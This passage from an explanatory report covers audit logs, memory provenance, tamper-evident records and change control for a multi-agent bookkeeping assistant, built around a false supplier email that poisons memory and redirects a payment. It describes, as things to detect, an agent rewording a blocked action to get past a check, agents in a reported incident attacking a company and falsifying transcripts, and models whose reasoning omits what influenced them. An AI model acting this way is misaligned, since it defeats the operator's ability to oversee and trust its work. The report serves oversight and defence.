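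A clear entry can even make a mistake more convincing. The email contained an unknown sender's claim, which the graph stored as a plain statement about Arden. Someone reading the email might notice an odd address or an unusual tone, but the extracted fact includes neither.

Rasmussen and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what extraction and search can lose. On questions about conversations averaging 115,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 60.2% correctly with the full conversation and 71.2% with about 1,600 tokens selected by Zep. But when the question was about something the assistant had said in a single session, accuracy fell from 94.6% with the full text to 80.4% with Zep, which lost some of the answers somewhere between extraction and retrieval. On questions about facts that had changed, the kind closest to the Arden case, Zep raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.2% to 83.3% but slightly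 lowered the smaller GPT-4o mini's, from 76.9% to 74.4%.

Zep's own staff ran these tests using models that are now old, and the results don't separate extraction errors from search errors. *Time and Space* (2026) adds that graph memories of this kind are built mainly for conversations and tested with questions about what someone said. Results may differ for supplier emails and invoices.

A small office may not need a graph to save space. If each of the assistant's 2,000 facts took 20 tokens, they would total 40,000 tokens, about a third of the length of those test conversations. The agent could read the whole file every time, and the bookkeeper could open the same file to see exactly what it had read. But the log would then show every fact as supplied to every task, so it would no longer help her narrow down which one mattered.

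A graph is most useful for tracing actions when it serves as an index to the original messages. The operator can look up Arden, see that the account changed on 14 March, and open the email to judge it for herself. She couldn't check the email if the graph had discarded the messages.

### What research on agent memory leaves out

Ding and colleagues' survey, from June 2026, treats a stored item as a record with eight parts:

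s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content and τ is a timestamp. The other six are the properties that determine whether anyone can control what the item does. According to the paper, most memory systems represent only the content explicitly.

| Property | Question | The false account number |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (a) | What permits this item to influence an action? | Only the mail subagent's general permission to write to memory |
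| Scope (c) | Who may use it, and for which tasks? | Any agent, for any task |
| Mutability (m) | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | A later email can replace it |
| Provenance (p) | Which sources and steps produced it? | One unconfirmed email |
| Recoverability (r) | Can someone find and reverse what it led to? | The payment is findable if the links exist, but the money may be gone |
| Actionability (k) | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | The mail subagent filed it as information, and the invoice subagent used it to direct money |

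The properties affect one another. An item that can direct money needs stronger authority and better provenance than one that records a supplier's delivery days. If a system stores both in the same way, it has no basis for treating them differently.

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by which stages of a stored item's life they address. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, audit in 88 (20%) and forgetting in 66 (15%). Rollback, which reverses decisions that a bad item affected, appears in 27 (6%). None of the works reports how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires. Authority is the rarest of the six properties, appearing in 72 works.

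These counts cover only the works the researchers collected, and many of the recent ones are preprints. A second person independently coded 236 works, with agreement of 0.82 on stages and 0.74 on properties. The searches deliberately looked for work on audit, deletion and rollback, so the low counts are unlikely to be due simply to poorly targeted searches. The gap seems to be narrowing, as the share of works that touched on forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although rollback alone stayed below 10%.

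Most memories may not need rollback. If an assistant remembers the wrong lunch order, somebody can just correct it. Ding and colleagues accept this for disposable information and limit their argument to stored items that have consequences. A supplier's bank details clearly belong in that group, even if most of the other 2,000 facts in the graph don't. The bookkeeper could require a source and confirmation only for the few kinds of facts that affect payments. Reviewing and reversing changes to these facts is part of controlling the whole system's state.

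The survey also proposes a test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, with a pilot version called AOEP-v0. The pilot presents a stream of events, examines snapshots of the stored state, and scores by fixed rules whether the system exposes what someone would need to govern and repair it. Ordinary memory tests instead score answers to questions. The researchers want tests like the pilot to cover restarts, conflicting facts, deletions, hostile entries and delayed consequences.

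An Arden version of the test might give the assistant the January invoice, the false email and the April correction. It would then check whether the state shows that the email replaced the old number, whether the withdrawn number remains in a summary, and whether the false fact can be traced to the payment it affected. An assistant could pass an ordinary memory test by recalling the latest account number and fail all three checks.

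The pilot's main result is that the memory software it examined does not expose some of the fields that such checks need. The pilot did not measure how often real systems act on false memories or how well they recover. Ding and colleagues call the protocol a prototype and list running it on real systems as an open problem.

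## What should the log record, and when can it be believed?

A log entry that reads "payment drafted, 2 April" would be accurate, but nobody could use it to trace the Arden payment back to the false email. A more detailed entry would help only if the bookkeeper, her bank and Arden Paper had reason to believe it.

### The fields of one record

In the trace of 2 April, record A4 is the invoice subagent's call to the payment tool. With the details an auditor needs, it might look like this:

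| Field | Record A4 |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 April, 10:14:07 |
| Agent and version | Invoice subagent, instructions version 7, and the name of the model that answered |
| Trace and parent step | Task A, started by brief A2 |
| Tool | draft_payment on the payments server, with the fingerprint of its definition |
| Arguments | Arden Paper, the full account number (ending in 9032), £4,200 |
| Result | "Payment drafted", with the bank's reference for the draft |
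| Facts read | Memory entry B4, through read A3 |
| Rule applied | "The bookkeeper approves every payment", as worded on 3 January. Outcome: wait |
| Approval | Required, not yet given |

The log includes the versions because a subagent may act differently after someone edits its instructions or the provider replaces its model. The rule needs a date because the office may tighten its rules after the fraud, and an auditor would still have to judge the payment by the rules in force on 2 April.

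When the bookkeeper approves the draft, the software should write a new record (A7) that refers to A4, and leave A4 unchanged. If the software instead changed A4 from "not yet given" to "approved", nobody could later tell an approval she gave at 10:20 from one somebody added on 9 April. A7 should also include what the approval screen showed, since that determines what she could have noticed.

Nian and colleagues describe a step more abstractly, as

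sᵢ = (typeᵢ, inᵢ, outᵢ, tᵢ, ctxᵢ)

For each action, the log should record the kind of action, its input, its output, the time and the context, including the state of any approval and the chain of callers. These details can be spread across several entries. For example, the agent's software might record the arguments of a call while a separate payment gateway records the result. The auditor can combine the two entries if both identify the same call.

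A log can leave out whole actions or leave out details of the actions it lists, so Nian and colleagues measure the two separately. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded for those logged actions. Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a payment draft (tool, supplier, account number, amount and result), and the office makes 12 drafts in a day. A log with only the tool and result for all 12 has a coverage of 100% and a fidelity of 2/5, or 40%. A log with all five fields for 6 of the drafts and nothing for the rest has a coverage of 50% and a fidelity of 100%.

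A log can have a high average fidelity and still omit the most important detail. For example, a log that omits only the account number has a fidelity of 80%, but it would be nearly useless in the Arden case.

Fuller records also contain more private information. Nian and colleagues suggest ways to limit this, such as recording selectively, blacking out or encrypting some details, or storing fingerprints instead of the originals. An auditor could use a fingerprint of the account number to check whether the office paid a particular account without seeing the number in the log. But the fingerprint would hide the number poorly, because a computer can quickly fingerprint all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers and look for a match.

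### How records form a trace

Records from different programs must fit together to form a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for these records and calls the record of one operation a span. Spans have trace and parent identifiers like those in a delegation record, so software can assemble the tree from A1 to A8 even if several programs wrote the records.

The log format also needs standard field names. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of names and their meanings, called semantic conventions, and has been writing a set for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and running of agents, with fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, any errors and the amount of text processed. It has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, so an auditor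 can tell if the provider substituted one for another.

Only the operation name and the AI provider's name are always required. Software should add the agent's name and version when it has them. Recording the messages sent to and from the model, which contain the arguments and results of tool calls, is "opt-in" because they are likely to include sensitive information. A default installation could therefore produce a trace of 2 April with no account number.

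The page has no field for an approval or for the rule that the software applied. Its field for the data source an agent used identifies a whole store, such as the office's memory graph, and not the entry for Arden. The office's software supplier would have to add fields for the approval, the rule and the entry. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, recommends keeping such additions alongside the standard fields so that general-purpose tools can still read the standard ones.

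Observability tools often save space by keeping only a sample of traces. A random 10% sample is enough for an engineer to tell whether the assistant has become slower, but there is a 90% chance that the tool discards the trace of any given payment. An auditable system has to keep every trace that involves money or a change to memory.

### How settled are the conventions?

The conventions now cover much of what an agent system does. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and 1.40 added retrieval. By August 2026, according to Wang, the conventions also covered planning, memory operations and the results of quality checks. The part on the Model Context Protocol includes a way to pass the trace's identifier to a tool server, so that the server's own spans can join the same trace. This works only if the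 server creates spans, and the bookkeeper sees them only if the company behind the server shares them.

OpenTelemetry still marks its AI conventions as "Development". In June 2026, it moved them to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system", the field for the AI provider, with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to newer names by default, so two programs in one office can use different names for the same thing. An auditor who searches for only one name will miss records that use the other.

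An office has no good reason to wait for a final version of the conventions, because a record with an outdated field name is better than no record. But the log should include the version each record follows, and somebody should check after every software update that the important fields still reach the log. Wang gives similar advice, but he works for a company that sells tools for collecting these records, so he has an interest in people adopting the conventions.

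A shared format can't help with actions that no software recorded. Some companies route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that passes on requests and logs them. Wang points out that the gateway can log only what goes through it. If the invoice subagent read a local spreadsheet on 2 April, the gateway's trace would not include that action.

### What a provenance graph adds

At 1,200 actions a day, the assistant would produce about 22,800 records between 14 March and 2 April. If they were sorted by time, the entry next to A4 might be about a calendar appointment. The parent identifiers don't connect A4 to the false email either, because they don't show what each step relied on.

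A provenance graph includes those missing links. Wang and colleagues build theirs from two kinds of node. "Evidence units" hold content, such as the false email, the memory entry and the account number in the tool call. "Execution units" are events, such as reading the memory graph or calling the payment tool. Each link's type shows whether one item started another, supplied its content, supported it or contradicted it.

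Software can extract a smaller graph from the full one, keeping only the links about content and evidence. The smaller graph makes it easier to answer questions like "What was this payment based on?", but it can't show how the run went. Suppose a check blocked the subagent's first attempt at the Arden draft, and the subagent then got a reworded version through. The smaller graph could look the same as it would after a clean run, because the account number came from the same email in both attempts. An auditor who wants to know whether the subagent got around a rule needs the full graph.

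The smaller graph also marks a weakness that the trace and the time-ordered list would not show. Wang and colleagues add a "candidate" link when content passed from one item to another but the record contains no judgement on whether the first supports the second. The link means that the first item may have contributed, not that it was good evidence. The link from the false email to the Arden payment would be a candidate link. The bookkeeper's software could hold every payment whose account number had only candidate links leading to it, which would give her a short list to check before any money is sent.

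The list in time order is still worth keeping. If someone widened the mail subagent's permissions a minute before it stored the new bank details, the log may not link the two events, and an auditor would notice the connection only by reading the entries in sequence.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the office has the rule "No payment to bank details taken from an unverified message". To check the Arden payment against it, software needs to know which account the office paid, where the account number came from, and whether anyone had verified it. Nian and colleagues call these the rule's required fields. In their notation, π is the rule, F_π is the set of required fields, and F̂(sᵢ; L) is the set of fields about step sᵢ that an auditor can recover from the log L. Software can decide the rule only if

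F_π ⊆ F̂(s₁; L) ∪ F̂(s₂; L) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₙ; L)

where s₁ to sₙ are the steps that could provide evidence. For Arden, these include reading the email, storing the bank details, retrieving them and drafting the payment, as well as any phone call to confirm them. The formula pools the fields from all these steps and requires that nothing on the list is missing. If even one required field appears in none of them, the condition fails and the outcome is "undecidable".

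| What the log has about the account | Outcome for the rule |
|---|---|
| The number | Undecidable. It could have come from a signed contract |
| The number and its source | Undecidable. It came from an email, but someone may have confirmed it |
| The number, its source and its verification status ("none") | Violate |

If the log has no field for verification, the operator can't answer the question any better from the 22,800 records of those nineteen days than from ten. Because the formula pools the fields, the software needs to record the missing detail in only one place. A verification field on memory entries would be enough, provided the payment record identifies the entry it used.

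The proof is short because it defines "decidable" as having every required field. In practice, fewer fields are sometimes enough to decide whether an action followed a rule. If the log shows that the account number came from a signed contract and not from a message, the payment complies, and nobody needs the verification field. The list of required fields should therefore include those that the worst case would need.

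The verification field also needs an explicit value for "nobody has checked this". If the field is blank, an auditor can't tell whether nobody confirmed the details or the software failed to save the confirmation. "Verified" needs a definition too, because a call to the phone number in the false email would reach the fraudster. The record should therefore include the number the bookkeeper called and the date the office first had it on file.

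Nian and colleagues measure the share of an office's rules that can be checked from its log. If one of five rules can't be checked, the share is 80%. This measure counts every rule equally, so an office could score 80% even if the rule it can't check is the one about where supplier payments go. It's safer to start by writing down the few rules that protect money, then work out which log fields are needed to check each one.

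### Has anyone changed the record?

The log of 2 April could have every field in the table and still be worthless in a dispute, because somebody may have edited it on 9 April. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. When the software writes record rᵢ, it computes a fingerprint from that record and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The function H turns data into a fingerprint. Each fingerprint is computed partly from the one before it, so the latest depends on every record so far.

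In a toy version, each record is a number, the starting fingerprint is 0, and each new fingerprint is the last two digits of 3 × (previous fingerprint) + (record). Someone later changes the second record from 42 to 24.

| | Original record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 42 | 84 | 66 |
| 3 | 9 | 61 | 07 |

The log still stores 84 beside the second record, but a checker who recomputes that fingerprint gets 66. If the forger replaces 84 with 66, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the log has 61 and the checker gets 07. Anyone could find a different record with the same toy fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to do that for a real function such as SHA-256.

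The forger can still remove every mismatch by recomputing all the fingerprints from the changed record onwards. Whoever controls the log can do this, and it doesn't take long. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes a way for agents in different organisations to identify and check each other, found that all its checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. Most of that time went on verifying signatures. At that speed, a laptop could work through 22,800 records in about four seconds.

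Deleting records from the end is even easier. If someone removes the third record in the toy example, the first two still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested this on a log with digital signatures. The checks missed the deletion of the latest entries because nothing recorded how long the chain should be, although they did catch a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments.

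### How an outside witness helps

The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone who doesn't control the log. Every evening, the bookkeeper's software could send her accountant the number of records and the full fingerprint, such as "31,400 records, fingerprint 7b2e…". The accountant only has to keep the message, which reveals nothing about suppliers or payments. If someone later deletes the record of 14 March and rebuilds the chain, the log up to that evening will have 31,399 records and a different fingerprint.

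The witness protects only what the log contained when the message was sent. If the software sends the message at 6 p.m. and the fraudulent payment goes out at 10 a.m., someone has eight hours to alter the record without leaving a mismatch. Hourly messages would shorten that to an hour at most. The witness also has to be independent. If the assistant can delete messages from the accountant's mailbox, or if the accountant could be to blame for the loss, the messages are much weaker evidence.

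Protection can't be added retroactively either. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log today can't establish whether someone changed it earlier. If the office first hired a witness on 9 April, it could prove that nobody had altered the log since then, but it couldn't rule out earlier changes to the record of 2 April, the day the bank would be asking about.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection from 0 to 3: none (0), append-only (1), which means nobody can delete or reorder entries, hash-chained (2), and signed (3). The ranking is slightly misleading because a log at level 2 or 3 can still allow deletions that level 1 rules out. An office buying software should ask about deletion separately, whatever level the supplier claims.

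Few systems seem to keep tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier works and found that only two provided them. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of such protection among the 71 works they surveyed, although they did not search exhaustively.

### Is anything missing?

A hash chain covers only the records written to it. If the mail subagent's software crashed on 14 March before it recorded the memory entry, the chain would be unbroken but the record would be missing.

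One precaution is to record the beginning and end of each stage of a task. If the log contains "approval started" without "approval finished", an auditor knows to look for the rest. If it contains neither, there may have been no approval, or the software may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage does not distinguish these two cases, and they suggest start and end markers as a possible solution. They also measure both how often something is missing and how much. A log with nine of ten stages could lack one step or a thousand, depending on which stage is absent.

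A gap in the log is ambiguous in the same way. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns in a November post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the log has no entries from the mail subagent for a whole Sunday, no mail may have arrived, or the logging may have failed at midnight. If the software writes "still recording" every ten minutes, the bookkeeper can tell which happened without any technical knowledge.

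If an action left no log entry and broke no pattern, the operator can find it only by comparing the log with an outside record, such as the bank statement.

### Who wrote the record, and is it true?

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed a record. The writer's software uses the key to compute a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If all five agents in the bookkeeper's assistant use the same key, a signature can't show whether the mail subagent or the invoice subagent signed the record. An agent that can read the key can also sign false records, so the surrounding software should hold the key where the agents can't reach it.

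A record can pass all of these checks and still contain a falsehood. The 14 March entry correctly records that the mail subagent stored an account ending in 9032 for Arden Paper, but Arden Paper's account does not end in 9032. A hash chain preserves the wrong number just as well as the fact that the subagent stored it, and a signature adds no evidence that the number is correct.

An auditor should therefore ask how the writer of a record could have obtained the information in it. The software that runs the agent transmitted the tool call, so its record of the arguments is strong evidence of what the agent sent. But none of the assistant's software had any way to determine Arden's real bank details.

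Investigators of a large incident in July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face, faced several of these problems at once. The *Brief independent investigation* by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 15 seconds on each would need more than 290 hours to read them. The records also had gaps, and some transcripts had been falsified. A hash chain would have helped little with the falsified transcripts if the text was already false when the software computed the fingerprint. Records that the agents could not write to would have been a better safeguard.

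### Recording an action before it happens

Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run, keeps separate records of this kind. It sits between the model and the software that carries out the model's requests. When a request arrives, Aegis extracts all the text from the arguments, searches it for signs of danger and checks the call against the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In every case, including when it blocks a call, it writes a signed, hash-chained record of the tool, the arguments, the time and the decision, along with the tool's output if the call ran.

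Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set before they took effect and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A call to a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so nobody in an office would notice the delay. At 1,200 calls a day, the delays would total about ten seconds.

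Two of the three creators of Aegis co-wrote the paper reporting these figures. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the evidence. The attacks were hand-picked, and even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, 48 successes in 48 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The false alarms might be the bigger problem for a small office. At the same rate, the assistant's 1,200 daily calls would produce about 14 false alarms a day, and after a few weeks the bookkeeper might approve them without looking. The rate for the assistant's calls could differ considerably, because the test used general calls such as file reads and database queries.

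Aegis would probably not have stopped the Arden payment on its own. The call contained a supplier's name, an ordinary amount and a valid account number, so a search for dangerous text would have found little. The office would have needed a rule to hold any payment when the supplier's account number had changed, and Aegis would have needed access to the previous number to apply it. The test is stronger evidence that complete, protected records take very little time to keep than that a filter can recognise fraud.

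### An agent's own account of its reasons

Aegis can record what an agent did, but the bookkeeper will also want to know why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text, like any later explanation, comes from the model whose behaviour is being checked. The surrounding software keeps its records independently of what the model writes about itself.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning gave a plausible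 route to the answer without mentioning the hint.

Another test gives a much more reassuring result. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both, with plausible arguments, can't have reasoned honestly both times. GPT-4o mini did this for 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning for only 0.04%.

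The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ so much because the paired questions reveal only contradictions, while the hints reveal omissions. Omissions are closer to the bookkeeper's problem. The invoice subagent could consistently and truthfully explain its draft by saying that the invoice was due and the amount matched, without mentioning that the account number was nineteen days old. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the percentages may no longer hold, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from paying invoices.

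An agent's explanation is still worth keeping, in a separate field labeled as the agent's own explanation. It may contain a lead that the other fields lack, such as "I used the newer of the two account numbers". It can also conflict with them. If the subagent writes that it used Arden's confirmed bank details but the verification field for them contains "none", the bookkeeper can see that something is wrong before she approves the payment.

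## How can the operator see the system's present state and every change to it?

On 1 April, the bookkeeper had good reason to ask which account was on file for Arden Paper and whether it had changed recently. The assistant's log contained the answer, but because the log was a list of events, she would have had to find every event about Arden and work out which ones still applied.

She would more likely have scrolled back through her conversation with the assistant, which is an even worse guide. The conversation keeps old instructions alongside the ones that replaced them. If she told the assistant in January to chase late customers after 14 days and in March to wait 30, both messages are still there. The conversation also leaves out changes that nobody discussed with her, such as the mail subagent's memory entry of 14 March. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) warns that an agent may even continue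 as if it had fixed a bug when the program hasn't changed.

An agent's behaviour depends on its conversations and memory graph, but also, according to Ding and colleagues, on its permissions, login credentials, task lists, scheduled actions and commitments to outsiders. They found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire, so an agent can keep a permission long after the operator has forgotten giving it.

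### A one-page status view

The alternative is structured state, which means that the software keeps the system's present condition in named fields. It can then generate a page like this whenever the bookkeeper opens it:

| Field | On 1 April | Last changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1 lead agent, 4 subagents, 40 tools on 6 servers | 20 March |
| Permissions | The invoice subagent can draft payments. No agent can approve them | 20 February |
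| Standing instructions | 9 in force, including "The bookkeeper approves every payment" | 17 March |
| Open tasks | 3 invoices to pay this week, including £4,200 to Arden Paper | 1 April |
| Facts that direct money | Bank details for 60 suppliers. One changed in the past 30 days: Arden Paper, from an email, unconfirmed | 14 March |

The last row could have prevented the loss, because it shows that nobody had confirmed the one recent change. Ordinary software should fill in the page directly from the fields, because a language model writing a summary could leave out the one supplier that mattered. Where the software can't see a value, such as the version of a program on another company's server, the page should show "unknown" and the date someone last checked.

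Some people who run their own assistants keep similar records in text files. *Agentic Engineering*, a programmer's account of building a personal assistant by describing it to a coding agent, mentions a roadmap file with sections for finished work, upcoming work and ideas set aside. A second file records the reasons for design choices. The programmer admits needing these files as much as the agent did. Miessler (2025), in *Building Your Own Personal AI Infrastructure*, describes a folder for each piece of work that holds its status, its success criteria and the evidence that it met them. His system has grown to 67 "skills" (packages of instructions for one kind of work) with 333 workflows.

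Both are technical people writing about systems they built for themselves, so their accounts don't show that a bookkeeper could do the same. Files that someone has to remember to update can also stop matching the system they describe.

### Computing the state from its changes

Event sourcing is a way to prevent that drift. The software stores every accepted change in order and computes the present state from those changes, so nobody edits the state directly. The bookkeeper's own ledger works the same way, since its balance follows from the entries and she fixes a mistake by adding a correcting entry and leaving the original in place.

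If Sₙ is the state after n changes and eₙ is the latest change, then

Sₙ = apply(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where S₀ is the empty state at the start. Here are four changes from the Arden example, with the part of the state they affect:

| | Date | Change | Who can draft payments | Arden's account on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | The assistant stores the account number from an invoice | Nobody but the bookkeeper | Ends in 4417 |
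| 2 | 20 February | The bookkeeper lets the invoice subagent draft payments | Invoice subagent | Ends in 4417 |
| 3 | 14 March | The mail subagent stores the number from the false email | Invoice subagent | Ends in 9032 |
| 4 | 9 April | The bookkeeper corrects the number | Invoice subagent | Ends in 4417 |

To reconstruct the state on 1 April, the software starts with nothing and applies changes 1 to 3. In the resulting state, the invoice subagent can draft payments and Arden's account ends in 9032. For 13 March, the software applies only changes 1 and 2, and the account ends in 4417. An auditor comparing the two dates can see that the account number is the only difference.

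Software that stored only current values would have overwritten 9032 on 9 April and left nothing to compare.

### Agent systems that work this way

Event sourcing is an established technique, and several recent projects apply it to language-model agents. In dos Santos Filho's design, agents can't write to the project or the log. An agent submits a proposed change in a fixed format, and ordinary software checks it against the rules for that kind of task. If the proposal passes, the software stores it, applies it and recomputes the list of tasks. The software then verifies the result by rebuilding the state from the log and comparing its fingerprint with that of the stored copy. In the bookkeeper's office, the fingerprints would differ if somebody had changed a supplier's account number without going through the log. The check wouldn't catch the false email, because the mail subagent stored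 its contents through the log.

The evidence for the design consists of two software projects. The first had 9 tasks and produced 49 events. The second used four agents on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours, and had finished 31 of its 50 tasks when the paper was written. The software rejected no proposals in either project, so neither shows how well the checks stop a bad one. The second log records only 30 completions for the 31 finished tasks. One task may have counted as finished from the start, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is the kind this log is supposed to prevent. Between the two projects, the number of event types fell from 15 to 5, because dos Santos Filho thinks a reader can infer steps such as file writes from the remaining events. The log is shorter as a result, but an auditor would prefer a direct record of which files an agent changed.

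*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that stores instructions, tool calls and results as events in a single log. Each event identifies the person or component that produced it and links to the event that caused it. A demonstration on three sample companies produced 671 events, and a reader can use them to trace each claim in an investment memo to the model call behind it. Because the demonstration uses recorded model and tool responses, anyone who runs it gets the same log. The paper doesn't test whether keeping such a log makes agents work better or helps people find errors faster.

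Recording events also takes little time here. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for coding agents, reports that storing an event takes less than 1 millisecond and recovering from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds. Rebuilding the state from a long history could be slower. Nakajima's software has to replay all the events in a million-event run because it can't yet start from a saved intermediate state.

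### The record of one change

A change record shows one change before and after, with its reason, author, approval and way of reversal. This is what the record for the false bank details could have looked like on 14 March:

| Field | Change 3 |
|---|---|
| What changes | Arden Paper's bank account, in the memory graph |
| Proposed by | Mail subagent |
| Reason | An email claims that Arden has new bank details |
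| Evidence | Link to the email of 14 March |
| Class | Needs approval first |
| Approval | Waiting for the bookkeeper |
| What it affects | Every future payment to Arden. The next is £4,200, due on 2 April |
| How to reverse it | Put back the account ending in 4417. This won't recover any payment already made |

The bookkeeper would probably start with the comparison:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
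| Account number | Ends in 4417 | **Ends in 9032** |
| Where it came from | Invoice of 12 January | **Email of 14 March** |
| Earlier payments to it | 2 | **None** |
| Confirmed by phone | No | No |

Programmers call this comparison a diff. The software should build it from the stored values, because an agent's own description could be accurate but useless. "Updated supplier details for Arden Paper" describes the change correctly but gives the bookkeeper no reason to call anyone about it.

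The reason is only the mail subagent's explanation, so a separate field should link to the email itself as evidence. Once she decides, the approval field should contain her name, her decision, the time and the version she saw. If the account number changes again after she approves it, her approval shouldn't apply to the new number.

The correction on 9 April gets its own record, which refers to change 3 and leaves it in place.

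### Which changes need approval?

With 15 seconds per change, she can't give each one this much attention, and most don't need it. She can sort them by asking whether a change has an effect outside the office, how easily someone can reverse it, whether it widens a permission, and whether it can influence later actions, especially ones that move money.

| Class | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
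| Approve first | The change has an outside effect that is hard to reverse, widens a permission, or alters a fact or rule that directs money | New bank details, a new tool server, permission to send email |
| Review later | It can influence later actions, but someone can reverse it before it does much harm | New wording for payment reminders, a customer's preferred contact |
| Log only | It has little influence and is easy to reverse | Arden's delivery days, a task marked as finished |

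If a change fits more than one class, the strictest should apply. Narrowing a permission can usually take effect without approval, but deleting a safety rule needs the same approval as adding a power. Some risky changes look like tidying. For example, merging Arden Paper with Arden Packaging would change which account receives the next payment, so the software should treat the merger as a change of bank details.

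Checking only whether an action could be undone would have missed the problem with Arden. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that lets an agent use a tool without review if the software can undo the tool's effects or a person has limited its reach in advance, for example to certain websites. The mail subagent's entry would have passed that test, because anyone could have put the old number back. But it did damage because the invoice subagent relied on it nineteen days later. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their classification doesn't judge whether an agent had a good reason for an action.

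Their system does get an important detail right by having software work out the class from what a tool can do. If a tool is declared more reversible than it is, the system won't start. In the bookkeeper's office, fixed rules should likewise assign the class based on which field changes, and the agent proposing the change should have no say in the class. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions when writing the policy, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that no later action can remedy.

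While change 3 waited for approval, Arden's account would still have ended in 4417. The software should also have held any payment to Arden until the bookkeeper decided, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

### Versions of instructions, and who wrote them

Named fields suit account numbers and permissions, but instructions are usually prose. Software developers track changes to text files with version control, most often a program called Git. It keeps every saved version with an author, a time and a short message, and shows which lines differ between any two versions.

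The invoice subagent was using version 7 of its instructions on 2 April. Suppose version 6 contained the sentence "If the account number on file differs from the one on the invoice, stop and ask," and someone removed it to shorten the instructions. Version 7 would look fine on its own, and the operator would discover the missing check only by comparing the two versions.

Memory can go into such files too. The assistant in *Agentic Engineering* keeps its memory as plain text that its owner can read, edit and put under version control. When the owner marks answers as wrong, a command condenses the accumulated corrections into standing rules. This is a convenient way to improve an assistant, but a model is writing text that will steer later behaviour, so someone should see the change before it takes effect.

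Eisenach and colleagues give each agent its own copy of a shared set of instructions. The agent can edit its copy, but only a person can publish the edits to the version that new agents start from. A script joins several numbered parts into Miessler's main instruction file, so an auditor would need both the file and the parts. In L3M, each agent's log begins with the complete instructions but omits some short notes that the software adds for particular models.

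Version control often doesn't show which agent made a change. If all five agents save files through the bookkeeper's account, every version will have her name on it. In Dos Santos Filho's format, each proposal must list the agent, the task and the attempt. The agent fills in these details itself, so the software should check them against the agent it actually started. For memory shared by several coding agents, *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) also records each event with its author and treats search indexes as rebuildable from those events.

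The author of a change may not be the person or agent that wanted it. The mail subagent wrote change 3, a fraudster's email prompted it, and nobody approved it. A change record should include who wrote the change, what prompted it, and who approved it, or note that nobody did.

### Restoring, replaying and compensating

On 9 April, the bookkeeper would ask someone to undo what happened. Undoing it could mean restoring the assistant's state, replaying the run of 2 April or compensating for the payment. A supplier that advertises "undo" may offer only one of these.

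The operator can restore the whole state of 13 March, but that would also discard every good change since. At 22 new facts a day, restoring it on 9 April would lose more than 500 facts. Reversing only change 3 and anything derived from it is better. L3M can return an agent to an earlier point without deleting the later records, but it can restore files only while Git still holds the saved copies.

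A restored agent can also repeat actions. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restarted from an earlier point may write a slightly different request for something it has already done. The outside service treats the request as new, and the office pays twice. The restored state therefore needs to include a list of the outside actions the agent has already taken.

Replaying means going through a run again to see what happened. If the software calls the model again during a replay, the answers can vary, so the replay may not reproduce the draft of 2 April. Nakajima's software stores each model answer under a fingerprint of the full request and reuses it during a replay whenever the request matches. It does the same with tool results, so replaying a payment doesn't send money. In strict mode, it reports the first event that differs from the original run.

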